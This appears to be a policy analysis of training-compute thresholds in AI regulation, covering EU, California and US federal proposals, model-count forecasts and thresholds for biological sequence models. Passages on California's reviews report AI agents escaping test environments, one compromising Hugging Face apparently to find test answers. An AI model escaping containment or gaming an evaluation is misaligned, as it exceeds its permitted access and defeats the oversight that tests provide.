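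Everyone else depends on outside estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's public database. Epoch uses the developer's published figures where they exist and otherwise infers the compute from hardware, cost or the performance of similar models. It expects its more confident estimates to be within a factor of about three of the true figure, and its less confident ones within a factor of about ten. If an estimate of 5 × 10^25 could be off by a factor of three, the true figure would be between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. The model would be above the EU's threshold but could be on either side of California's. If the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the range would be 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, and the model could be above or below either threshold.

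## Where should the line be, and who moves it?

Lowering a compute threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones. The best threshold depends partly on how burdensome the duties attached to it are.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models and misses more dangerous ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, perhaps threefold a year. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP when the largest models use that much and only they have some dangerous ability. After two years of fourfold growth, the largest models use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Many more developers can then afford to use 10^26 FLOP, and many of the models they train will be ordinary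 products. But a developer can now reproduce the original dangerous ability with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The legislature can't correct both errors by moving the threshold. After two years, it would have to raise the threshold sixteenfold to cover only the leading models, but cut it to a ninth to keep covering models with the original ability. Those two thresholds differ by a factor of 144, so people who disagree about the number may be disagreeing about what the law is for.

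### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers would release above each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast of chip supply and use and the 6.3-fold historical growth in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They gave the 3.4-fold figure three times as much weight, which they acknowledge was a subjective choice.

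They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving customers and other uses. To divide the training compute among models, they used a regular pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023, in which about 90% of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next tenfold band down, and so on. They varied the largest model's share of the year's training compute between 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

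The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models rises each year, as does the total. In the median forecast, 22 models cross 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

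Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within their 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They also caution that their totals are not counts of regulated models. Some models are available only in China, some may not be general-purpose, and some were on the EU market before the rules applied. But the forecast also leaves out companies that may become subject to the rules by modifying a large model.

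So far in 2026, the number of models above 10^26 looks lower than forecast. Epoch AI's list had three in May, the bottom of the range forecast for the end of 2025. The list is incomplete, though. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch count of 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, but the May 2026 figures add up to only about 18. Models don't drop below a fixed threshold over time, so the two counts must be based on different rules or estimates.

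Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is better evidence, because it comes from a developer that knows how much compute it used. It casts doubt on the assumption that leading developers will keep putting most of their training compute into ever larger released models. They may be using more of it for experiments, for serving customers, or for models they keep for internal use. David Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models, by contrast, would fit the forecast, whose median is two models at that level by the end of 2026.

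If the forecast turns out too high, regulators will have fewer models to supervise, but the danger won't necessarily be lower. If the count stays low because developers have become more efficient, that suggests that some models that should be covered are falling below the threshold.

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in August 2026, and the median forecast for the end of the year is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP. If that forecast is right, staffing will be a problem. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the requirements for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether.

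### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

The current dispute in the United States is over lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic (2026) proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, but only for large developers. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

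With the size test, a low compute threshold would burden far fewer start-ups. Jack Clark estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, but few earn $500 million a year. But like any company test, the size test would exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks responded the next day that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes.

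His objection depends on whether the bill contains the size test. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the rules should apply "only" to developers that meet both conditions. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the size test to the framework and not to the bill, so it is uncertain whether the draft kept the test.

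Without the size test, Sacks would have a strong case. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^25 FLOP will cost less than $2 million by 2028, and the law would then cover many start-ups.

The size test would exempt nearly all start-ups, but two weaker forms of his objection would remain. First, the $500 million cutoff would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, so more companies would exceed it over time. Second, some large companies that aren't frontier developers fine-tune big open models. If the law counted the original model's compute, as Curl thinks California's does, these companies could meet the compute condition without much training of their own. They might then dispute how much of their revenue comes from AI, which is hard to determine for a company that has added AI to all its products.

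Safety advocates criticised the bill for nearly the opposite reason. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026 after releasing their discussion draft in June. He found the rulemaking power very strong in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's bill, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Such limited rulemaking power fits poorly with the framework's call for a yearly review of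 who is covered.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic plans to revise the draft. Cimino also wrote that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, but he meant the level of harm that would justify blocking a model, not the amount of compute.

Flexible thresholds have opponents too. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, an early critic of the FRONTIER Act conceded that the bill would not end open model releases, but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. Bullock saw some sense in limiting such powers if one doesn't trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

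### California's two reviews

California produced one set of AI recommendations in November 2026 and expects another by January 1, 2027. Only the second set deals with the 10^26 threshold.

Governor Newsom requested the November recommendations in an order he issued in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked for proposals on outside evaluators, a way to shut models down, and wider incident reporting. The Government Operations Agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16.

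The main proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) are mandatory safety standards with independent testing, an emergency shutdown power, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these would itself move the 10^26 line, and they would become binding only if the legislature enacted them.

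It would also have to decide whom to cover. The governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes standards for major developers of advanced models. If legislators want the narrower group, SB 53 already has a definition based on the 10^26 threshold.

Under one proposal, which Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California could cap the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. The cap would apply to the company's research as a whole, so a company could exceed it without training any model above 10^26 FLOP.

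The Department of Technology conducts the January review. SB 53 requires the department to recommend every year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

McCandlish cites the Hugging Face incident as a case in which the 10^26 threshold missed a powerful model. The incident happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI safety evaluation. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly, an agent escaped its test environment, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

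If OpenAI used less than 10^26 FLOP to train that model, the model was not a frontier model under SB 53. OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer if it had trained another model above that threshold, but the duties tied to frontier models would not have applied to this one.

However, a lower compute threshold might not have affected the reporting of the incident much. Jefferson Public Radio notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report. thezvi makes a similar point about the harm thresholds that Anthropic's draft took from California law. The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The incident therefore supports widening the definition of a reportable incident, as Newsom's order proposed, more than it supports choosing a particular compute figure.

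### Ways to move the line

Legislators can decide every change to the threshold themselves, give the decision to a regulator, or write a rule that moves the threshold automatically. The table compares five methods by how well each lets a developer predict which rules will apply to a planned training run.

| Method | Who moves the line? | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| California's yearly recommendations | The legislature, by passing a new law | Low, because changes are slow and public |
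| Agency proposal with a vote in Congress | Congress, by joint resolution | Low, for the same reason |
| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Moderate, because the figure could change during a long run |
| Line relative to the largest model | Whoever trains the largest model | High, because it depends on competitors' secrets |
| Formula written into the law | Nobody, once the law has passed | Low, but the formula may be wrong |

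In California, the Department of Technology must aim for definitions that cover models and developers "at the frontier". The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists five things for it to consider: similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

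Compute thresholds are simpler than capability evaluations and can be applied earlier, so the department is more likely to recommend a new number than a new kind of threshold. It is less clear whether that number should be higher or lower. For a definition aimed at the frontier, it should rise if most leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train, but fall if Anthropic's are typical. The department stopped taking public input on June 1 (California Department of Technology), six months before McCandlish's disclosure, but it must also consider recent evidence.

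After the report, the legislature still has to pass a bill. An amendment on the same calendar as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendations. At threefold progress a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds in that time.

A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also leave the decision to move the threshold with legislators. It would require government testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Developers would have plenty of warning of any change, but a divided Congress could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

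The EU gives more of the decision to its regulator. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after algorithms or hardware improve. It does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power in an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can move the figure up or down. It had not changed it by July 2026.

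Lowering the threshold would create the most uncertainty. A company might plan a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming it was safely below the threshold. If a delegated act then cut the threshold to 3 × 10^24, the company could have two weeks to notify the Commission and face duties it had not budgeted for. The months allowed for objections give some warning, and the company could still argue that its model posed no systemic risk.

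Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold that moves with the largest model. For example, at the start of each quarter, a regulator could identify the largest model so far and cover every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35. A steady count would let a regulator plan its staffing.

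The stable forecast follows from their assumptions about how developers divide compute. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of the year's training compute, which is near the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale. If models are spread evenly across the top tenfold band on the same scale, the average one takes about 39% as much compute as the largest. With 90% of training compute going to that band, the number of models in it is

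0.9 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

The calculation does not use the size of the largest run, so the count stays the same however fast the runs grow. It would change if a single company came to dominate training, or if many more companies trained models near the frontier. The historical counts do not rise steadily either, with 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

A relative line is hard to apply because the regulator has to know how much compute the largest run used, which developers keep secret. A line set at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26 FLOP if that run took 10^27, as Sacks's figure suggests, but 2 × 10^25 if it took 2 × 10^26. A developer could not work out the line for itself, and a competitor's new model could move it while the developer was still training. Publishing the line would also reveal how much compute the leading company had used.

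A relative threshold also serves only one of the two purposes. It would keep covering the leading models, but as the frontier advanced it would stop covering older or smaller ones, even if they were still just as dangerous.

A formula in the law could serve the other purpose by lowering the threshold every year in line with algorithmic progress. Developers would know the threshold years in advance, but the legislature would have to guess the rate of progress. Estimates of the rate range from 1.9 to 5.5 times a year, so a threshold that started at 10^26 could fall to anywhere between 6 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 after three years. If the legislature chose the faster rate and the slower one was right, the law would cover many small developers unnecessarily, and the legislature would have to pass another law to correct the mistake.

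A notice period would make any of these methods more predictable. If a new threshold applied only to training runs that began at least six months after its publication, developers could plan each run knowing which rule applied. Some might start runs early to avoid a stricter threshold, and the threshold would always be slightly out of date. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls only 1.7-fold in six months, which is small compared with the tenfold disagreement over how much compute the leading models take.

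## Why was the threshold lower for biological sequence models?

In 2023, biological sequence models needed far less compute than language models, so a threshold chosen for language models would not have covered them. Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 therefore extended the reporting rules to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

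Both figures were interim thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The interim threshold mattered for biology because a sequence model could easily fall outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of DNA would take about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would have too few parameters to meet the definition, which also required broad data, and DNA alone would hardly count as that. But its developer would still have had to report it, because the interim threshold applied to "any model" that exceeded it.

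The research centre CSET wrote that the lower threshold would mean more oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones. The duties were the same for both, but they applied to biological models at a lower level of training compute.

### Where did 10^23 come from?

The order gives no reason for the number. The closest thing to an official explanation came eight months later, when the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese technology. The Treasury wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 or 10^24 operations could enable worrying uses of biotechnology, including the design of biological weapons. This explains why officials worried about such models, but not why they chose 10^23. The Treasury asked for comments on both figures. Its final rule, also in the Federal Register (2024), cites the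 order's thresholds and "related rationales" without stating those rationales. The government does not seem to have published a derivation.

The rest of the explanation has to be inferred, and the largest part is probably model size. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covers nearly a hundred models. The largest, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. A threshold of 10^26 would have been more than 160 times higher. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Even at that rate, the largest would not have reached 10^26 until about the end of 2025.

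Treasury later chose its own thresholds partly by looking at how many models existed at each power of ten of training compute. If the White House used a similar method, 10^23 would have been a natural choice, because it covered the largest known biological model and left out the dozen or so between 10^22 and 10^23.

Specialisation is another likely reason. Most of the text a language model trains on has nothing to do with biology. If a thousandth of the tokens in a 10^26-operation run were biological sequences, the run would use about 10^23 operations on them, as many as a sequence model at the lower threshold uses in all its training. The match with the order's two figures may well be a coincidence, and equal compute wouldn't guarantee equal ability. But Treasury considered a similar idea in 2024, when it asked whether its rules should allow for specialised models that need less compute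 because their training data is better.

Another reason is the severity of the potential harm. A pathogen that spreads can kill far more people than an attacker could reach directly, so a regulator might accept many unnecessary reports to avoid missing one dangerous model. The White House did not yet know how likely that danger was. According to CSET, the same order told the Department of Homeland Security to find out which types of AI model posed the greatest biological and other weapons risks, and asked for a National Academies study of generative models trained on biological data. The White House set the threshold before it had the results, which is easier to defend in a temporary rule than in a permanent one.

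### Helping novices and helping experts

Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes two ways that AI could make a biological attack more likely or more deadly. A chatbot might help someone with little training find, understand and apply knowledge that experts already have. A specialised biological tool might help a skilled person do something that no expert can do yet, such as designing a pathogen that spreads more easily than any known one. CSET adds that such tools might also help an attacker get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

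Halstead thinks most biological tools pose little risk. He also thinks scientific novices can rarely use them, because they require both programming skill and knowledge of biology. But he notes that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. A tool that made those people more capable would be dangerous even if it were useless to everyone else.

A general threshold mainly addresses the danger from chatbots. Chatbots learn virology from broad training on a huge amount of text, so the models most useful to a novice have tended to be among those trained with the most compute. The link between compute and usefulness is much less certain for specialised tools. The best biological sequence model might take 10^24 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it.

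The order described the biological danger in terms of novices too. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model gives the example of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make or use weapons. Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on testing, developers also had to report any test results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. So the 10^23 clause was the one part of the reporting rules likely to cover tools for experts, but the duties it triggered had been written with chatbots in mind.

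The mismatch is clearest in testing. A tester can ask a chatbot for dangerous information and compare the answer with what experts know. To test whether a biological tool can design a dangerous virus, someone might have to generate a new design and make the virus to see if it works. Halstead thinks this would often be too dangerous and too expensive. A developer that sensibly decided against such tests would have had no results to report, and the government would have learned that the model existed but little about what it could do.

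The two risks can also combine. Halstead describes a general-purpose AI system that takes a request in plain language, chooses and runs a suitable biological tool, and turns the result into laboratory instructions. In 2024 he judged that such systems were not yet good enough to make a novice dangerous. AI agents have since become much better at writing and running programs, which lowers at least the programming barrier. A general threshold might cover the agent but not the biological tool it runs.

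### The Commerce and Treasury rules

The Commerce Department left the biological threshold out of its proposed reporting rule. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) in September, would have made developers report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. Commerce said in the preamble that it would address the 10^23 threshold for biological models "in a separate survey".

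Commerce did not explain the separation, but one practical advantage was that it could say the rule burdened only large companies. It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all of them were well-resourced technology firms. It therefore certified that the rule would not have a significant effect on a substantial number of small organisations. That would have been harder to claim at 10^23, because a training run that size cost about $70,000 at Jack Clark's 2024 prices. Four months later, President Trump revoked the order that had required both the rule and the survey.

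The Treasury's investment rule lasted longer because it rests on a different executive order, issued in August 2023. Since January 2025, the rule has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that develop AI systems above a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25 operations in general and 10^24 for systems trained on primarily biological sequence data. The biological threshold is ten times higher than in the 2023 AI order and the general one is ten times lower, which narrows the gap from a thousandfold to tenfold.

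Investors must also notify Treasury when the company's AI system, whatever its type, was trained with more than 10^23 operations but is not covered by the ban. If a Chinese company trained a biological sequence model with 5 × 10^23 operations, the investor must notify Treasury; at 2 × 10^24, the investment is illegal.

According to the Federal Register, three commenters objected to the biological figure or made suggestions about it. One asked for 10^24, which Treasury chose. Another thought the government should regulate the use of biological data separately. The third wanted only a notification requirement, arguing that the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive, that life-science research is unusually open, and that notifications would help the government understand these models. Treasury kept the ban and wrote that its thresholds captured a number of models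 from China with national security implications, including some trained primarily on biological data, but it did not name them. The largest biological model in Epoch AI's data would have been below 10^24, so Treasury either knew of larger ones or was describing its thresholds loosely.

Congress put the investment programme into law in December 2025, in the COINS Act. The act contains no compute thresholds and leaves the technical parameters to Treasury, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. In October 2026 Treasury proposed replacing the thresholds, and the tests based on a system's intended use, with a broader ban on investing in the development of any "super intelligence", according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). WilmerHale's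 *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) interprets that term to cover any AI system. The proposal would also add biotechnology as a separate restricted sector.

The law firm Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that the public can comment until December 7, 2026, and that the existing rule stays in force for now. The 10^24 figure is therefore still law, and may be the only compute threshold for biological sequence models that is. If Treasury adopts the proposal, it will remove the figure because the broader ban makes it unnecessary, not because officials decided that small biological models were safe.

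### Do current laws cover biological models?

Treasury's rule regulates investors and does not require developers to test a model, protect it or tell anyone about it. Most of the laws that do place such duties on developers would not cover a biological sequence model. The example in the table is a model trained only on DNA with 5 × 10^24 operations, fifty times the 2023 threshold.

| Instrument | Would it cover the model? | Why? |
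|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes, the developer would have had to report it | Above 10^23 |
| Commerce's proposed rule (2024) | No | The text has only the 10^26 threshold |
| Treasury's investment rule (in force) | Only if the developer is Chinese, and then only investors have duties | Above 10^24 |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Probably not | Narrow abilities, and no language, image or video output |
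| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Below 10^26, and probably not a foundation model |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | No | Considers only cyber capabilities |

Under SB 53, a frontier model must exceed the compute threshold and also be a foundation model. A model that reads and writes only DNA would probably not qualify as a foundation model, even if it took 10^27 operations to train. California could therefore lower the threshold a thousandfold and still not cover most biological sequence models, unless the legislature also changed the definition.

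The model in the table easily exceeds the European Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidelines would probably exclude it, as they do the weather model, because DNA sequences are not language in the ordinary sense. In 2024, Halstead thought it unclear whether biological tools could still qualify as general-purpose by being versatile enough. Some do many biological tasks, but their range is far narrower than a chatbot's, and some of the riskier tools do only a few.

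The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose, so this power doesn't cover biological sequence models. The Act's separate category of "high-risk" systems doesn't cover them either. The relevant list classifies systems by the use their developers intend, such as assessing people's credit, and developers don't intend their tools for making weapons. Halstead adds that the list omits biological weapons and that the Commission cannot add a new area of risk without legislation.

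Halstead expected models that combine language with biological sequences to count as general-purpose under the Act. The EU would therefore cover a chatbot that could also design proteins, but not a better protein-design model that lacked language abilities.

### Should biology have its own threshold?

The most practical objection is that the lower threshold could burden academic research. A handful of companies train the leading language models, but university groups and small companies in many countries train biological ones. The Commerce Department's proposed definition of a "company" allowed for academic institutions and research centres. Commerce estimated that its reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. Divided among fifteen respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. A large AI company could easily spare the time,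 but a university laboratory might have to take it from a researcher. The separate biological survey could have been shorter, though.

The burden would also have spread to more models. If compute had kept growing eight- to tenfold a year, successors to the models just behind the leader in 2023 would have passed 10^23 within about a year, and many of them would have been harmless. Halstead warns that developers might move abroad to avoid regulation, which is easier for a small group than for a company with huge data centres.

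Some of the duties also make little sense for this field. For example, the duty to describe protections against theft is of little use when most developers of biological sequence models publish the parameters for anyone to download. A developer could accurately report having no protections, but the government could already learn that from the download page. The duty would be more useful before release, while the developer could still decide not to publish.

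Another objection is that the order didn't explain why only biology got a lower threshold. Its definition of a dual-use model also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. None of these got a lower threshold, even though the order had a separate temporary test for cyberattacks. Yet a model trained only on chemical structures, or only on software flaws, could also be small and specialised.

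The government did not explain why it treated biology differently, but there are reasons to do so. Chemical weapons do not reproduce as pathogens do, so their worst case is smaller. Hacking ability has come mainly from large general models, which the 10^26 threshold was meant to cover. Biology also had an established group of specialised models trained on large public databases, so officials could at least name the kind of data that worried them. These arguments support a separate threshold for biology more strongly than the specific number 10^23, and they would weaken if small models became dangerous in chemistry or hacking.

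The best argument for a separate threshold is that without one, regulators may have no routine way to learn about specialised models. This supports a duty to notify regulators. So does Heim and Koessler's principle that a cruder proxy calls for lighter duties, since compute is probably a cruder proxy in biology than in language. The commenter who asked Treasury for a notification duty made essentially the same argument. A short, one-time notice before release would give a government most of what it could learn from an operation count, and would be manageable for a university laboratory.

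## When is a model trained "primarily" on biological sequence data?

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Its definitions section defines "integer operation", "synthetic biology" and "omics" (the molecules that make up a cell), but not "primarily" or "biological sequence data".

No agency seems to have supplied the missing definitions. The Commerce Department repeated the phrase in its 2024 proposed rule without defining it, and the Treasury apparently did the same in its investment rule. The later laws in California, New York and Illinois have no biological threshold, so they don't need a definition.

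The wording still matters to American investors. Treasury's rule bans them from investing in a Chinese company that trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations if the training data is primarily biological sequence data. Otherwise, they only have to notify the government.

### More than half of what?

The most natural meaning of "primarily" is "more than half". Epoch AI used that meaning when it assessed Galactica-120B, a language model trained on scientific text and some protein and genetic databases. Training Galactica took more than 10^23 operations, but Epoch AI concluded that the order's biological clause probably didn't cover it, because biological data was not the majority of its training data. "Primarily" could also mean "more than any other kind". A data set of 45% DNA, 30% English and 25% computer code would then be primarily biological, even though less than half of it is biological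 data.

Both meanings require a unit of measurement. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion letters of DNA and 500 billion tokens of English text. The table assumes four characters per English token and, for the rows that count examples, 1,000 tokens per English document.

| Unit | DNA | English text | DNA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, with one DNA letter each | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 67% |
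| Tokens, with six DNA letters each | 167 billion | 500 billion | 25% |
| Raw characters | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 33% |
| Examples, with DNA cut into pieces of 1,000 letters | 1 billion | 500 million | 67% |
| Examples, with DNA cut into pieces of 100,000 letters | 10 million | 500 million | 2% |

By the 6ND estimate, training the model takes 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP with one DNA letter per token and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP with six. Both totals exceed 10^23, so coverage depends on whether the training data is primarily biological. If that is measured in tokens, the order would have covered the first version but not the second, even though both are trained on the same DNA and text.

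The share of training compute is a fourth possible unit. Under the 6ND estimate, every token takes the same amount of compute, so this share equals the share of tokens if the developer counts a token each time the model trains on it. Developers often train on some data more than once. If this developer used six-letter tokens and trained on the DNA three times but the text only once, the model would train on 500 billion tokens of each. DNA would then account for exactly half the compute, which is short of a majority.

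Repetition happens in practice. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) describes ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion unique tokens. By the 6ND estimate, that much compute is enough to train a model of this size on about 1.8 trillion tokens, so training must have used each unique token more than twice on average.

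The share of compute probably fits the order best, since the clause is about computing power. Developers can also calculate it from records they already keep, but they can change it by tokenizing the data differently. Counting raw characters avoids that problem, but there is no reason to treat one letter of DNA, which has four possible values, as equal to one letter of English. Counting examples is the worst option, because a developer can cut a long sequence into as many pieces as it likes.

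### Which data count?

DNA, RNA and protein sequences clearly count as biological sequence data, but other data about the same molecules is harder to classify. According to the *ESM3* paper, EvolutionaryScale trained its ESM3 model on the three-dimensional structure and function of proteins as well as their sequences. The company converted all three into tokens, hid some of the tokens, and trained the model to fill them in.

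The more sensible reading of "sequence data" is data that records the order of units in a molecule, which excludes protein structures. Structures are usually sets of atomic coordinates, but EvolutionaryScale devised a way to write each one as a string of letters so that a language model could learn from it. Read literally, "sequence data" might cover those strings, but then the law would depend on the file format, and a developer could avoid it by training on the coordinates directly. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) also treats structures as separate from sequences in the wording it proposed for a future law, "biological sequence and/or structure data".

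Labels that describe a protein's function are even further from sequence data, since many are keywords a person could read. But they may be what makes a sequence useful to a designer, who wants to know what a protein does as well as its amino acid sequence.

Someone could argue that synthetic sequences aren't biological data, because they don't come from any organism. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company started with 2.78 billion natural proteins and used synthetic data to expand the set to 3.15 billion sequences, 236 million structures and 539 million proteins with function labels. A law that excluded synthetic sequences would be easy to evade, because a developer could replace natural sequences with slightly altered copies. It would also be hard to draw the line between real and computed data. Epoch AI points out that over 95% of the 252 million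 proteins in UniProtKB, a standard database, were translated from DNA sequences by computer, not measured directly.

Despite these doubts, ESM3 probably counts as trained primarily on biological sequence data. Sequences make up about 80% of the entries on its model card, counting each sequence, structure and set of function labels as one entry. Sequences of natural proteins alone make up 71%. The share of compute used on sequences is harder to work out, because ESM3 processes a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A model trained on 40% sequences and 60% structures would be covered only if structures counted as biological sequence data.

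Scientific text is the easiest to exclude, since an English article about a virus is not a sequence. But some training examples mix text and sequences. OpenAI trained a protein-design model, GPT-4b micro, partly on proteins along with written descriptions and the sequences of related proteins. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the whole example or only the protein's sequence.

### Between the two thresholds

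Even a precise definition of "primarily" would leave a gap between the order's two thresholds. Consider a general model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 24 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

If 5% of the tokens in a 10^25 FLOP training run are biological sequences, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP are used to train on them. That is five times the biological threshold, but the threshold doesn't apply because 95% of the data is something else. The general threshold doesn't apply either, because it is 10^26 FLOP. A model trained only on DNA would be at the biological threshold with 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the biological compute in the mixed run.

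A developer could train a model with just under 10^26 FLOP, using just under half of it on biology, without triggering either threshold. The biology portion would be almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or almost 500 times the biological threshold. Treasury's thresholds are closer together, so a developer could use at most about 5 × 10^24 FLOP on biology without triggering its ban, which is five times its biological threshold.

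Epoch AI described this gap in 2024, estimating that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences averaging 200 letters, or 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per letter. A typical model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the time used around ten trillion tokens, so a developer could have included all of these sequences and still had a data set that was only 14% biological. Training on them would have used about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than EvolutionaryScale used to train ESM3.

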